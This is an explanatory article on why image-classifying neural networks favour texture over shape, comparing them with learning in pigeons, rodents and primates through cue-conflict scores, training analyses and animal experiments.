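When a composite image combines the outline of one category with the surface of another, standard ImageNet-trained networks usually name the surface's category, while people usually name the outline's. This finding still stands, but the size of the difference is uncertain because the textured backgrounds, the icons, the unrecognisable textures and the scoring rule all affect it.

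Geirhos and colleagues concluded that networks classify by local textures instead of global shapes. The silhouette and anagram experiments agree well with the claim that networks don't classify by global shapes. The claim that they use textures is harder to defend, since many of the cues may be small contours, which Burgert and colleagues would call local shape. The term "local features" would probably cover the evidence from both sides.

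The claim also does not hold for convolutional networks in general. The original study showed that retraining could reverse the preference, and the modern training recipe makes ResNet-50 much less dependent on local detail without changing its architecture.

### Recent scores

The 624 networks had shape biases between about 10 and 60 per cent in 2023, and these figures are now mainly of historical interest. Very large transformers, models that combine vision with language, and image generators used as classifiers have scored higher. To classify a picture with a generator, one picks the class name that lets the generator best account for the picture. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) found human-level scores for three such generators.

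*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports the range in the table below for models that answer questions about images in words. The range was similar when the models wrote captions instead, apart from outliers as low as 38.2 per cent. Most of these models scored higher than a CLIP network that many of them use as their visual component, which scored about 60 per cent, so the language component may influence whether a model relies on shape or texture. The study's systems date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores may be a poor guide to current ones.

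The most recent figures for large models come from *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, February 2026), which compared several of them with people.

| Model | Shape bias | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Parti (image generator) | 92% | 2023 |
| Stable Diffusion (image generator) | 93% | 2023 |
| Models answering questions about images | 52.9–73.8% | 2024 |
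| Imagen (image generator) | 99% | February 2026, as in 2023 |
| ViT-22B (transformer with 22 billion weights) | 87% | February 2026 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 (transformer trained on images and text) | 60% | February 2026 |
| The same OpenCLIP network, test images blurred | 96% | February 2026 |
| People | 96% | February 2026 |

Two later studies examine how training affects this preference. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) combines the training goals of generators and ordinary classifiers. The balance between shape and texture answers depended on the mixture and varied considerably between object categories. The purely generative version gave erratic results because its classification layer had never been trained. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) reports that language guidance during training shifts networks towards shape when they are tested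 on conflict images made from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

### Why a human-like score need not mean a human-like process

Wolff and colleagues pointed out that Imagen's score of 99 per cent might come from its low input resolution, rather than from learning human-like vision by generating images. Imagen shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, while the other networks receive 224 by 224, and shrinking an image removes fine detail, including much of its texture.

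Shrinking the test images to 64 pixels and enlarging them again raised the shape bias of OpenCLIP, a network trained without any generative goal, from 60 to 91 per cent. A mild blur raised it to 96 per cent, the same as for people. The network itself was unchanged, but the blur had weakened the texture cue that competes with shape. An ordinary ResNet-101 reached 80 per cent with a somewhat stronger blur, slightly more than the 78 per cent a ResNet-50 had reached in earlier work after retraining on noisy images.

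A stricter comparison asks whether a network fails on the same images as people do. Error consistency measures this with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their accuracies. If each is right on 80 of 100 images, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68 per cent. If they actually agree on 84 per cent, kappa is (0.84 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.5.

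Across 17 sets of altered images, the average error consistency (kappa) between people was 0.43. Imagen scored 0.31 with people, while ViT-22B scored only 0.26, slightly below OpenCLIP's 0.28 despite having a far higher shape bias. Blurring raised OpenCLIP's score to 0.37. As the blur grew stronger, error consistency with people peaked and then fell, while shape bias kept rising. Even with a perfect kappa, a network and a person could still give different wrong answers, because kappa does not measure which wrong answer each gives.

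Wolff and colleagues think the effect of blurring reflects a real similarity to human vision. The eye's optics and the first stages of neural processing also remove fine detail, and the blur that best matched human errors removes about as much detail as people lose when they see an image for a fifth of a second. If so, some of the human preference for shape in these experiments may come from the brief exposure, and it could be weaker when people have time to take in the surface. The two systems would then be alike partly in the information that reaches them, though they could still process it very differently.

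## Why training favours local cues

Retraining on stylised images can reverse a network's preference for texture, so the preference must depend at least partly on training. For training, engineers choose the photographs and labels, the architecture, and the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises. They also usually alter the photographs during training, for instance by cropping them at random. Researchers have tried to vary these choices one at a time.

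### What the labels reward

BagNet's accuracy shows that small patches predict ImageNet labels well. Predicting them may even require attention to surfaces, because ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar shapes, as Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) point out in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* tested whether networks have trouble learning shape by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 on pictures in which shape and texture varied independently. Some copies were trained to name the shape and others the texture. The fairest comparison came from Navon figures, which are large letters built from small copies of another letter. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small one, and AlexNet needed fewer examples and less training to learn the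 large one. BagNet-17, which sees only 17-pixel patches, did better on the small letters.

Ordinary convolutional networks can therefore learn shape when the labels require it. But in this experiment only one cue predicted the labels at a time. In most ImageNet photographs of cats, both the fur and the outline indicate "cat", and the fact that a network can easily learn each cue on its own doesn't determine which one it will rely on more when both are present.

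### How one cue crowds out another

A small calculation shows how two equally reliable cues can end up with very different influence. Let the label $y$ be +1 for cats and −1 for elephants. The texture cue $x_T$ is +2 for cats and −2 for elephants, while the shape cue $x_S$ is +1 and −1. The larger scale stands for a stronger signal, such as one that covers more of the image. The network's score is $s=w_Tx_T+w_Sx_S$, and training minimises the squared error $\tfrac12(y-s)^2$. Each step of gradient descent then changes a weight by

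$$\Delta w=\eta\,(y-s)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, here 0.1. Both weights start at zero. Cats and elephants produce the same changes, because the error and the cue both reverse sign.

| Step | Error before the step (cat) | Texture weight | Shape weight | New score (cat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
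| Limit | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

At the end of training, texture contributes 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 to the score and shape contributes 0.2. A cue with twice the scale has four times the influence because its weight grows twice as fast and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score. Without the texture cue, the shape weight would have risen to 1, but it stopped at 0.2 because texture had removed the error that drives learning.

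A cat with elephant skin gets a score of 0.4 × (−2) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, so this small network classifies it as an elephant, although the shape cue alone would have been enough to classify it as a cat.

Frequency has a similar effect to scale. If both cues had a scale of 1 but shape were visible in only half the images, the first step would add half as much to the shape weight. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) analyses a case in which one feature occurs in every example of a class and another in only some of them. Neither occurs in the other class, so the presence of either one identifies the class. The trained network still has low confidence in examples that contain only the rarer feature. The paper calls this gradient starvation.

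Training also favours cues that a simple weighted sum can use. Suppose a picture shows a cat whenever two signals have the same sign and an elephant whenever their signs differ. Each signal alone is positive as often for cats as for elephants, so the changes to its weight cancel out on average. The network first has to form a hidden unit that responds to the combination, and meanwhile a simpler cue can remove most of the error. Recognising the relation between two distant parts of an object probably depends more on such combinations than recognising a patch of fur does, although a network can't read either one directly from the pixels.

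Most classifiers minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error. The error that drives learning then depends on how far the probability of the correct class is from 1, so it shrinks without reaching zero. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect of this shrinking error with a network of 500 hidden units that separates two groups of points in a plane. The network used both the horizontal and the vertical position in one arrangement, but when a slight shift of the points made the horizontal position sufficient, it ignored the vertical one. Nothing in the objective rewarded it for learning a second cue. Geirhos and colleagues mention in their shortcut paper that a modified objective can force a network to use all the available information.

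Real cues are seldom perfect, and a network may prefer a less reliable cue if it is easier to use. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* by separating how well a cue predicts the label from how easily a network can use it, which they call availability. In their artificial data, one cue was right 90 per cent of the time and the other was less reliable but had a larger scale. When the difference in scale was large enough, networks preferred the less reliable cue. This bias increased with the number of layers.

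In pictures of a coloured circle and a coloured square, where each colour gave some evidence about the class, ResNet-18 was biased towards the larger shape even when its colour was the less reliable guide. This supports an explanation for texture bias given in Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, that far more pixels carry information about an object's texture than about its boundary. The explanation is also consistent with an experiment by Tartaglini and colleagues, in which networks chose shape more often when the background texture in cue-conflict images was faded.

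Purely linear networks showed little bias in the 2023 study, which seems to contradict the calculation above. The results probably differ because each cue in the calculation was perfect, so many combinations of weights would have removed the error, and scale determined which one gradient descent reached. When cues are imperfect, the second can correct some of the first one's mistakes, so a linear network has one best solution, which it eventually reaches whatever the scales. Hermann and colleagues found that a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create a bias, and supported this with a mathematical analysis of very wide networks. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) extends the idea to realistic datasets by measuring how closely a cue matches the patterns that a network learns fastest.

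ImageNet training shows some signs of this order of learning. The texture study tested Inception-ResNet v2, a large convolutional network, on cue-conflict images throughout training. The share of answers that matched texture peaked very early and then declined.

### Other objectives and other architectures

If the labels cause the bias, a network that learns without labels might not have it. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several tasks without labels, then froze its convolutional layers and fitted new final layers to ImageNet labels.

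| Training task | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Name the class | 21.9% | 75.8% |
| Detect how far the image has been rotated | 32.3% | 44.4% |
| Match altered copies of an image (Exemplar) | 14.4% | 41.8% |
| Generate images and encode them (BigBiGAN) | 31.9% | 55.4% |
| Match altered copies of an image (SimCLR) | 37.0% | 69.2% |
| Name the class, with SimCLR's image alterations | 40.4% | 76.3% |

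The rotation task may reduce texture bias because a texture that looks the same in every orientation does not help solve it. But the last two rows of the table suggest that the task matters less than how the images are altered. SimCLR crops, recolours and blurs its training images, and a network trained on labels with the same alterations had a slightly higher shape bias than SimCLR. Every network in the table still favoured texture. The new final layers were all trained on ImageNet labels, which may have restored some of the bias that the other tasks had reduced.

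Changing the architecture also had modest effects. Replacing all the convolutions in a ResNet-50 with local attention, which weights nearby positions by their content, lowered its shape bias from 23.2 to 20.2 per cent. Three CORnets, designed to resemble the primate visual pathway, scored 14.9, 20.3 and 36.7 per cent, and the one that best matched brain and behavioural data scored only 20.3. Across 16 accurate ImageNet networks trained with the same settings, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias.

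Architecture can still determine which cues a network is able to use. BagNet cannot use relations between distant parts, however it is trained. The network that distinguished stars from moons by their location was fully connected, with a separate weight for every pixel. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used that shortcut, which should hold at least for convolutional networks that average over positions at the end.

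### Cropping, colour and noise

Standard ImageNet training crops a random rectangle from each photograph, covering 8 to 100 per cent of its area, and resizes it to fill the network's input. A small crop of a cat may contain nothing but fur. Random cropping therefore makes the outline a less frequent cue than the texture. Hermann and colleagues compared random crops with fixed central crops in four networks. Central crops raised shape bias by 5 to 9 percentage points but lowered accuracy by 3 to 9 points.

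They then added other changes to ResNet-50's training, each applied to a random half of the images. Each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it.

| Training | Shape bias | Answers matching shape | Answers matching texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| + colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% |
| + blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% |
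| + noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| + crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| + alterations to 75% of images | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| + three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

The share of answers matching shape more than tripled, so the rise in shape bias does not come only from weaker texture recognition. The full recipe also improved accuracy on hand-drawn sketches from 22.4 to 30.5 per cent, but it lowered ordinary accuracy by 5.5 points. Nearly all of that loss came from the noise and the later steps. Colour distortion and blur together raised shape bias by 11 points without lowering ordinary accuracy.

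The learning rate also affected texture bias. Hermann's team found that large learning rates reduced it on a 16-class version of ImageNet, which complicates the idea that networks simply learn the easiest cue. According to Geirhos and colleagues, large learning rates favour simple patterns that many examples share, so they should increase texture bias if texture were always the simpler pattern. Hermann's team suggests that a high learning rate makes training noisier, and that this may work like adding noise to the images.

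"The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks" concludes that the statistics of the training data matter most. Its experiments support this if "data" includes the changes engineers make to the photographs. Engineers use random cropping to improve accuracy, but it also adds a bias toward texture that the labels alone do not explain.

### What a texture-biased network still represents

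A network that labels the image "elephant" may still contain information about the cat's outline. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze networks trained on ImageNet and recorded their internal activity in response to the cue-conflict images. They trained two linear classifiers on this activity, one to identify the shape and one to identify the texture. Random guessing among the 16 categories would be right 6.25 per cent of the time.

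| Layer | Shape decoded | Texture decoded |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, last convolutional stage | 77.9% | 65.6% |
| ResNet-50, just before the final averaging | 66.2% | 80.9% |

AlexNet favoured texture, following shape in only 37.5 per cent of its usable answers, even though shape was easier to decode than texture at its last convolutional stage. In the layers that followed, shape became harder to decode and texture became easier. In ResNet-50, shape became harder to decode after the network averaged its features over positions, as one would expect if some of the shape information lay in where the features were.

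The bias therefore arises partly in the readout, the later steps that turn features into a decision. If texture already predicts the label, training on ImageNet need not give shape much weight in the readout. The decoding result does not show that the network uses the shape information, since the new classifier received shape labels and could pick out signals that the original readout did not use. "Shape" here may also include fairly local contours, although BagNet-17 had difficulty learning shape from the same images, which suggests that 17-pixel patches do not contain enough of it.

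### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods try to shift the preference by changing what the network learns from or by adding a term to the objective.

| Method and training images | Shape bias | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Event-camera teacher, ImageNet | 21.2 → 37.5% | 73.9 → 69.7% |
| Edge-map teacher, ImageNet | 21.2 → 27.0% | 73.9 → 71.1% |
| Explicit language guidance, TinyImageNet | shift towards shape | 58.7 → 65.6% |
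| Implicit language guidance, TinyImageNet | shift towards shape | 58.7 → 60.0% |
| Frequency-based regularisation, CIFAR-10 | not measured | 84.8 → 84.2% |

An event camera records changes in brightness at each pixel instead of complete pictures, so edges stand out and uniform surfaces don't appear. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) used distillation, in which a student network learns partly from the correct labels and partly from a teacher network's class probabilities. The teacher had learned from event recordings of ImageNet photographs, while the student saw the ordinary photographs. A student that learned only from the teacher reached just 53.5 per cent accuracy, because the teacher's own accuracy was only 48.4 per cent.

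The control with edge maps suggests that edges explain some, but not all, of the change in shape bias. On sketches, however, the two students improved by about the same amount (4.4 and 4.2 points), so the higher shape bias brought little extra benefit there. The event-trained student also lost accuracy faster than the ordinary network when test images were cut into ever smaller tiles and shuffled. Kihara and colleagues take this as further evidence that the student relies on shape, but the evidence is weak because the false edges where tiles meet could be especially disruptive for a network that relies on edges.

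Event distillation still lowered accuracy under a stronger training recipe, at 70.8 per cent against 75.9. Simple image alterations seem to increase shape bias with a smaller loss of accuracy. Hermann's ResNet-50 reached a shape bias of 48.7 per cent and lost 3.1 points of accuracy, although the comparison is rough because the networks and training differed. However, the features learned by the event-distilled student scored 1.6 points higher on average across 19 other image-classification tasks.

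Language guidance gives the network information that a class label leaves out. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* tests two versions. In the explicit version, a language model turns a description of each class into a list of numbers, and an extra term in the training objective encourages the features of images to be as similar as their class descriptions are. A cat and a dog should then have more similar features than a cat and a truck. The implicit version passes the image features through a frozen piece of a language model before they reach the classifier.

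The explicit version improved ordinary accuracy on every dataset tested. The implicit version lowered it from 94.8 to 93.4 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 77.0 to 74.1 per cent on CIFAR-100, but it often resisted shortcuts better. In one experiment, waterbirds appeared against water in most training pictures but against land in the test pictures. Accuracy on these birds rose from 12.5 per cent to 18.2 with explicit guidance and 20.2 with implicit guidance, so the networks still relied heavily on the background. The implicit version used a different optimisation method from the baseline, which may account for some of the differences.

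In *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs*, Ranabhat, Wang and colleagues (2025) penalised a network when its first three convolutional layers responded differently to an image and a blurred copy of it. Accuracy rose from 70.9 to 72.8 per cent on blurred test images but fell from 51.5 to 49.6 per cent on noisy ones. Despite its title, the study did not measure shape bias. Training with blur would be expected to improve accuracy on blurred images whether or not the network had learned anything about shape.

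### Which pressures animals share

Animals in experiments are also rewarded for correct choices, even when they rely on a cue the experimenter did not intend. The rats that seemed to tell colours apart would have earned their reward whether they saw the paint or smelled it. Comparative psychologists call this unintended cue learning, and Geirhos and colleagues see shortcut learning as a common feature of biological and artificial learning systems. Following the psychologist Lloyd Morgan, they caution against crediting a network with a high-level ability if a shortcut can explain its performance.

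The blocking effect in animal learning is a closer parallel. Once an animal has learned that a flash of light predicts food, it sometimes fails to learn about a second cue that predicts food equally well. Similarly, if the network in the calculation above first learns from texture alone, the texture weight rises to 0.5 and the error falls to zero, so a shape cue introduced later gains no weight. Blocking occurs only some of the time in animals, so the calculation can be at most part of the explanation.

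Limited capacity is a less convincing shared cause. Animals and networks can both store only so much, but the network in the gradient-starvation example had 500 hidden units and only two coordinates to learn. It used only one because that one was sufficient, although it had room for both. Geirhos and colleagues compare shortcut learning to speakers saving effort by saying "plane" instead of "airplane". The analogy is loose, since standard training does not penalize a network for the computation it uses.

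Animals and networks probably differ even more in their need for speed. A hungry or hunted animal gains from a quick decision, whereas a standard network performs the same number of operations on every image. Speed also does not always favour local cues. Navon found in the 1970s that when small letters are arranged to form a large one, people process the large letter faster than the small ones. In the cue-conflict experiment, people chose shape after seeing each picture for only a fifth of a second.

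Animals also learn under conditions that ImageNet lacks. Quanta Magazine suggests that people favour shape because they live in a three-dimensional world, see objects from many angles and can touch them. The point about angles is debatable, because turning an object changes its outline and may leave its texture much the same. Changes in distance and lighting seem more likely to favour shape, since a texture such as fur becomes too fine to see from far away. Movement and depth also help separate an object from its background, which should make its outline easier to use. The event-camera study does not test this, because it recorded flat photographs on a monitor.

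Having a body and a variety of tasks may matter too. An animal that has to grasp an object or walk around it needs to know where the object ends, which it can't learn from the surface pattern. Sanja Fidler, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Quanta Magazine that a network her group trained to outline objects as well as name them became better at naming them. Language may also push children to attend to shape. When psychologists taught very young children categories of words that drew attention to shape, the children later knew more nouns than children without the training.

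Pigeons and rats also move, perceive depth and handle objects. If they still sort pictures by local features, these abilities cannot be enough to produce a preference for shape. The experiments may be partly responsible for the animals' reliance on local features, because choosing between flat pictures for food is much more like ImageNet training than like the rest of an animal's life.

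## Local features and texture in pigeons, rodents and other animals

The standard pigeon experiment resembles ImageNet training. A hungry pigeon sees a photograph, pecks at a key, and gets grain if the choice was right. In the first such study, in 1964, Herrnstein and Loveland rewarded pigeons' pecks only when the photograph contained people. Later experiments mostly offer several keys, one for each category. Soto and Wasserman (2014), in *Mechanisms of object recognition*, review fifty years of such work. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs of cars, chairs, flowers and people, and they do nearly as well with new photographs.

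As with BagNet, accuracy alone does not show which features pigeons use. Pigeons can also memorize the answers for individual photographs. When experimenters assign photographs to keys at random rather than by category, pigeons still learn the right key for each photograph, though more slowly. They must therefore notice details that distinguish one chair from another as well as features that most chairs share.

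### How pigeons combine features

To find out which features matter, experimenters alter them and measure how the pigeons' choices change. According to Soto and Wasserman, many features influence a choice at once, and a linear function describes their joint effect well:

$$\text{tendency to choose } c = b_c+\sum_i w_{c,i}\,f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if absent, $w_{c,i}$ is the weight of that feature for category $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. Removing a feature changes the tendency by the same amount whatever else the picture contains. BagNet adds up its patch scores in much the same way.

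The linear formula describes how pigeons combine features but does not specify what the features are, so it does not show that pigeons use a bag of features. In one of the studies behind the linear finding, Huber and Lenz used Brunswik faces, schematic drawings that vary in measurements such as the distance between the eyes. That distance is a spatial relation between two parts, but it can be included in a sum just as a local feature such as a patch of fur can. The linear result therefore does not test whether pigeons rely on local features, are insensitive to arrangement or have a texture bias.

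### Learning from prediction errors

Soto and Wasserman explain how features get their weights with a model based on two assumptions. The first is that each picture activates a set of elements, some of which occur in most pictures of a category and others in only a few. The second is that learning depends on prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal receives and the reward it expected. In its simplest form, this is the learning rule from the cat-and-elephant calculation, with the reward $r$ in place of the label:

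$$\Delta V_i=\eta\Big(r-\sum_j V_j\Big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the strength of the link between an active element and the chosen response, $\eta$ is again the learning rate, and the sum over all active elements is the expected reward.

As an invented example, suppose every picture of a chair activates one element that all chairs share and one that is unique to that picture. All links start at zero, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The table gives the expected reward after ten rewarded trials.

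| Training | Trained picture | New picture of a chair |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, shown ten times | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Ten pictures, each shown once | 0.72 (average) | 0.65 |

With a single training picture, the element shared by all chairs and the element unique to that picture always occur together and gain equal strength, so only half of the learning carries over to a new chair. With ten pictures, the shared element gains strength on every trial, while each unique element gains strength only when its own picture appears. Learning about the trained pictures is slower, but much more of it carries over. Real pigeons show the same pattern when experimenters increase the number of training pictures.

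The model also explains why pigeons first sort photographs by category even when doing so causes many errors. Wasserman and colleagues used four keys and divided the photographs in each category between two of them, so a pigeon could do well only by memorising every photograph. The birds first learned which two keys went with each category and chose between those, which is right half the time. They learned the individual photographs only later. In the model, the elements that a category's photographs share occur more often than those unique to one photograph, so they gain influence first.

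A stricter test relied on the blocking effect described above. Soto and Wasserman first trained pigeons on a task where pictures from the same category were assigned to different keys. They then removed half of the pictures so that the remaining key assignments matched the categories. The birds already knew these answers, so they made few errors and had little reason to learn the categories. They later sorted new pictures less well than control pigeons that had trained only on the second task, and people showed the same effect.

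Two good cues can also compete when they appear together from the start, as texture and shape did in the cat-and-elephant calculation. Psychologists call this overshadowing. Kirkpatrick-Steger and Wasserman found a trade-off of this kind in pigeons. The more a bird relied on the shapes of an object's parts, the less it relied on how the parts were arranged. A pigeon's use of local features may therefore depend partly on the training task, and two birds in the same experiment may use different cues.

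The model does not predict which visual cue pigeons will rely on, because its elements have no visual content. It also does not explain why pigeons that have learned to give the same response to two dissimilar categories transfer new learning about one category to the other. Still, the evidence for error-driven learning in pigeons is good, and Soto and Wasserman suggest that it takes place in the basal ganglia, which birds and mammals inherited from a common ancestor. If they are right, pigeons and people share this kind of learning because of common descent, and networks resemble both because engineers gave them a similar rule, so neither resemblance would be a case of convergence.

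### Scrambled cartoons and drawings

In 1980, Cerella trained pigeons to tell drawings of Charlie Brown from drawings of other Peanuts characters, then rearranged Charlie Brown's head, torso and legs. The pigeons responded to the jumbled figures as they had to the intact ones, and Cerella concluded that they were insensitive to the global organisation of objects. The title of his 1986 paper, *Pigeons and perceptrons*, refers to the perceptron, an early artificial network that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. According to Soto and Wasserman, Cerella's theory was that pigeons represent an object by its features, without explicit information about the spatial relations among them.

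The cartoon experiment directly tested whether pigeons ignore how parts are arranged, but only for large parts. Charlie Brown's head stayed in one piece and may have been enough to identify him. ResNet-50 likewise kept most of its accuracy when the shuffled tiles were large.

Later work found that pigeons do notice how an object's parts are arranged. In *Pigeons Are Sensitive to the Spatial Organization of Complex Visual Stimuli*, from 1993, pigeons learned to distinguish line drawings of four objects and then saw the same drawings with their parts rearranged. Accuracy fell sharply but stayed above chance. In a second experiment, pigeons learned to distinguish four arrangements of the same parts with high accuracy. In one test of this kind, four birds averaged 76 per cent correct, where guessing would give 25 per cent.

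All four pictures in the second task had the same parts, so a system that only counted parts could not have learned the task. Pigeons can therefore use the arrangement of parts when food depends on it. They might do so from small details where parts meet, as BagNets can with visual anagrams, so the result does not prove that they see the overall layout.

Differences between the drawings could explain why the two studies disagree. A cartoon head probably has details that no other character shares, whereas it is harder to identify an object from a plain line-drawn part, such as a handle, without seeing what it is attached to. Error-driven learning would then give spatial relations more weight for the plainer drawings. This is only a guess, because the studies differed in other ways too.

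Van Hamme and colleagues deleted half of each object's contour, trained pigeons on the remaining half, and tested them on the other half, which shared no local features with the first. The pigeons recognised the new halves with considerable accuracy. At first this seemed to prove that they had worked out the structure of the whole object.

Soto and Wasserman found, however, that a bag-of-features model could also recognise a complementary half. They connected their learning rule to a version of HMAX, a feedforward model of the primate object pathway that had developed its features from natural images. The model did not explicitly record how features were arranged, but its pool of features implicitly carried some of that information. Texture synthesis likewise retained some information about position. Recognising a complementary half is therefore compatible with a bag of features, as long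 as the features are rich enough.

The combined model matched pigeons better than it matched people, even though researchers had designed HMAX to describe primates. Like pigeons trained on a single picture of an object, it had trouble when the object's viewpoint, size or shading changed, which people handle better. Soto and Wasserman think this difference may come from how each species learns to select relevant information, since people can quickly test a simple rule and ignore the rest, while pigeons may have to find the useful features slowly through reward.

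### Seeds, pixels and texture

Pigeons eat grain, so they have a natural reason to inspect small things closely. *Systematic Analysis of Pigeons' Discrimination of Pixelated Stimuli* (Delius and Delius, 2019) describes early experiments in which pigeons chose between two patterns of five seeds, one like a z and the other like a plus sign. The seeds in one pattern were edible, and those in the other were glued to the board. After 12 sessions, the birds chose the edible pattern at least 70 per cent of the time.

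When the experimenters gave each pattern its own colour, accuracy rose to 98 per cent. They then mixed red and blue seeds within both patterns, and the pigeons tended to peck at seeds of the previously rewarded colour, almost regardless of the pattern. The pigeons were following a local cue over the arrangement of the seeds, but the cue was colour, so this was not a test of texture bias. Pecking at one promising seed also makes sense for an animal that eats seeds one at a time.

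In the main experiment, which used lights instead of seeds, six pigeons learned to distinguish a Z-like pattern from an H-like one, each made of 13 lit pixels on a five-by-seven panel. Delius and Delius then tested them on 84 pairs of altered patterns, many with pixels missing or moved, without rewarding their choices. The pigeons preferred patterns that shared many lit pixels with the rewarded training pattern and avoided those that shared many with the unrewarded one. An index based on these matches correlated with the choices at 0.74, so it accounted for about 55 per cent of their variation.

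A pixel counted as a match only if it was lit in the right place, so the result supports reliance on local features but is evidence against insensitivity to their arrangement at this scale. This kind of matching resembles the variant of BagNet that weights each patch by its position.

Delius and Delius also looked for pixels that mattered more than others. In the average over all six birds, eight pixels of one pattern and six of the other stood out, and they formed a few clusters. But an index based on these pixels did no better (correlation 0.73), and the clusters did not appear in individual pigeons' data. The birds probably relied on different pixels, as one might expect if several cues earn the same reward.

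Experiments with large shapes made of small ones have not settled whether pigeons generally favour local information. *Production and perception rules underlying visual patterns* contrasts a study by Cavoto and Cook, in which pigeons learned more readily from the local level, with one by Goto and colleagues that suggested the opposite.

There is less evidence on texture. In one discrimination task, pigeons that saw either intact pictures or only their texture learned faster and became more accurate than pigeons that saw only shape. Texture was therefore the easier cue to learn in those pictures, but the task did not test texture bias because the two cues never conflicted.

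### Recordings from the pigeon forebrain

In *The effect of progressive image scrambling on neuronal responses*, Clark, Chilcott and Colombo (2022) recorded from three areas of the tectofugal pathway, the pigeon's main route for detailed vision. The birds saw pictures of a human face, a pigeon face, grain and a basketball, both intact and cut into 20 to 1,209 shuffled pieces. They only had to avoid pecking while a picture was on the screen and did not have to identify it.

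The entopallium, the first forebrain area on this route, responded about equally to intact and scrambled pictures. It feeds the mesopallium ventrolaterale, where neurons tended to fire more as the scrambling increased, although some fired more to intact objects. A third area, NIL, responded clearly more to intact pictures, and its response fell as the pieces became smaller. This looks like the pattern in primates, where IT also responds less as scrambling increases.

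Clark and colleagues doubt that the resemblance is close. Only 4 of the 44 visually responsive neurons in NIL (9 per cent) responded best to the intact objects and progressively less to scrambled ones, compared with the 35 of 40 (88 per cent) they cite for monkey IT. Scrambling also adds false edges and disrupts the broad patches of light and dark, so the experiment could not separate sensitivity to arrangement from sensitivity to fine and coarse detail. Neurons in NIL may simply prefer coarse detail. Their main input comes from a part of the entopallium that mostly processes motion, which also makes shape coding less likely.

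Clark, Porter and Colombo (2019), in *Searching for Face-Category Representation in the Avian Visual Forebrain*, looked for neurons that respond only to faces, which monkeys have in large numbers. They recorded from four brain areas in 13 pigeons and found no such neurons. They suggest that pigeons may attend to local features and so not perceive a face as a combination of parts.

Another explanation is the task. The pigeons had to distinguish two sets of pictures, and each set included intact, scrambled and partly covered versions of one pigeon's face. Intact and scrambled faces from the same set earned the same reward, so the birds had no reason to treat them differently. This kind of training could well weaken a response to whole faces.

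### Mice and moving figures

The best-known mouse study in this field, *Mice and primates use distinct strategies for visual segmentation* (Luongo, Liu and colleagues, 2023), tested whether mice can use a motion cue for segmentation, which means separating an object from its background. A moving object covers some parts of the background and uncovers others. This happens only at the borders of real objects, so it can reveal an object even if its surface looks exactly like the background.

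The mice saw a touchscreen with a square on the left or right and earned water by touching the correct side. The square and its background always moved back and forth in opposite directions. There were three versions of the task. In one, the square contained stripes at right angles to those of the background. In another, the two sets of stripes had the same orientation but did not line up. In the third, the square and the background were both blotchy noise with a mix of coarse and fine detail like that of natural scenes, so the square was hard to find without the motion.

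| Version | Accuracy of mice in first training | Drop on new patterns, in percentage points | Square's position decoded from 200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed stripes | 88% after 7 days | 2.5 | 89% of variance |
| Misaligned stripes | 77% after 9 days | 6.6 | 53% |
| Natural textures | about 71% after 13 days | 20.6 | 9% |

Two macaques exceeded 90 per cent in all three versions within their first session.

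Luongo and colleagues then tried to teach mice the hardest version by gradually changing the crossed stripes into natural textures. After 26 sessions, three of four mice could do the task, but they had memorised which side of the screen went with each of the four training pictures instead of learning to use the motion. On seven new textures, their average accuracy fell to 60 per cent, where guessing would give 50. When the researchers showed the familiar textures as still pictures, the mice still averaged 87 per cent.

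Macaques, by contrast, transferred to new textures without trouble, but their accuracy on natural textures collapsed when the motion stopped. Mouse lemurs, which are tiny primates, also succeeded with new natural textures, while treeshrews failed as mice did. Treeshrews are neither rodents nor primates, so the difference is not simply between rodents and all other mammals.

Poor eyesight probably doesn't explain the mice's difficulty. Mice see much less detail than monkeys do, but treeshrews and mouse lemurs see about equally sharply and got opposite results. The mice also learned much faster when the square moved over a still background, so they could see movement of that size. They had difficulty when two textures moved against each other, which mice probably seldom encounter because natural backgrounds mostly stay still.

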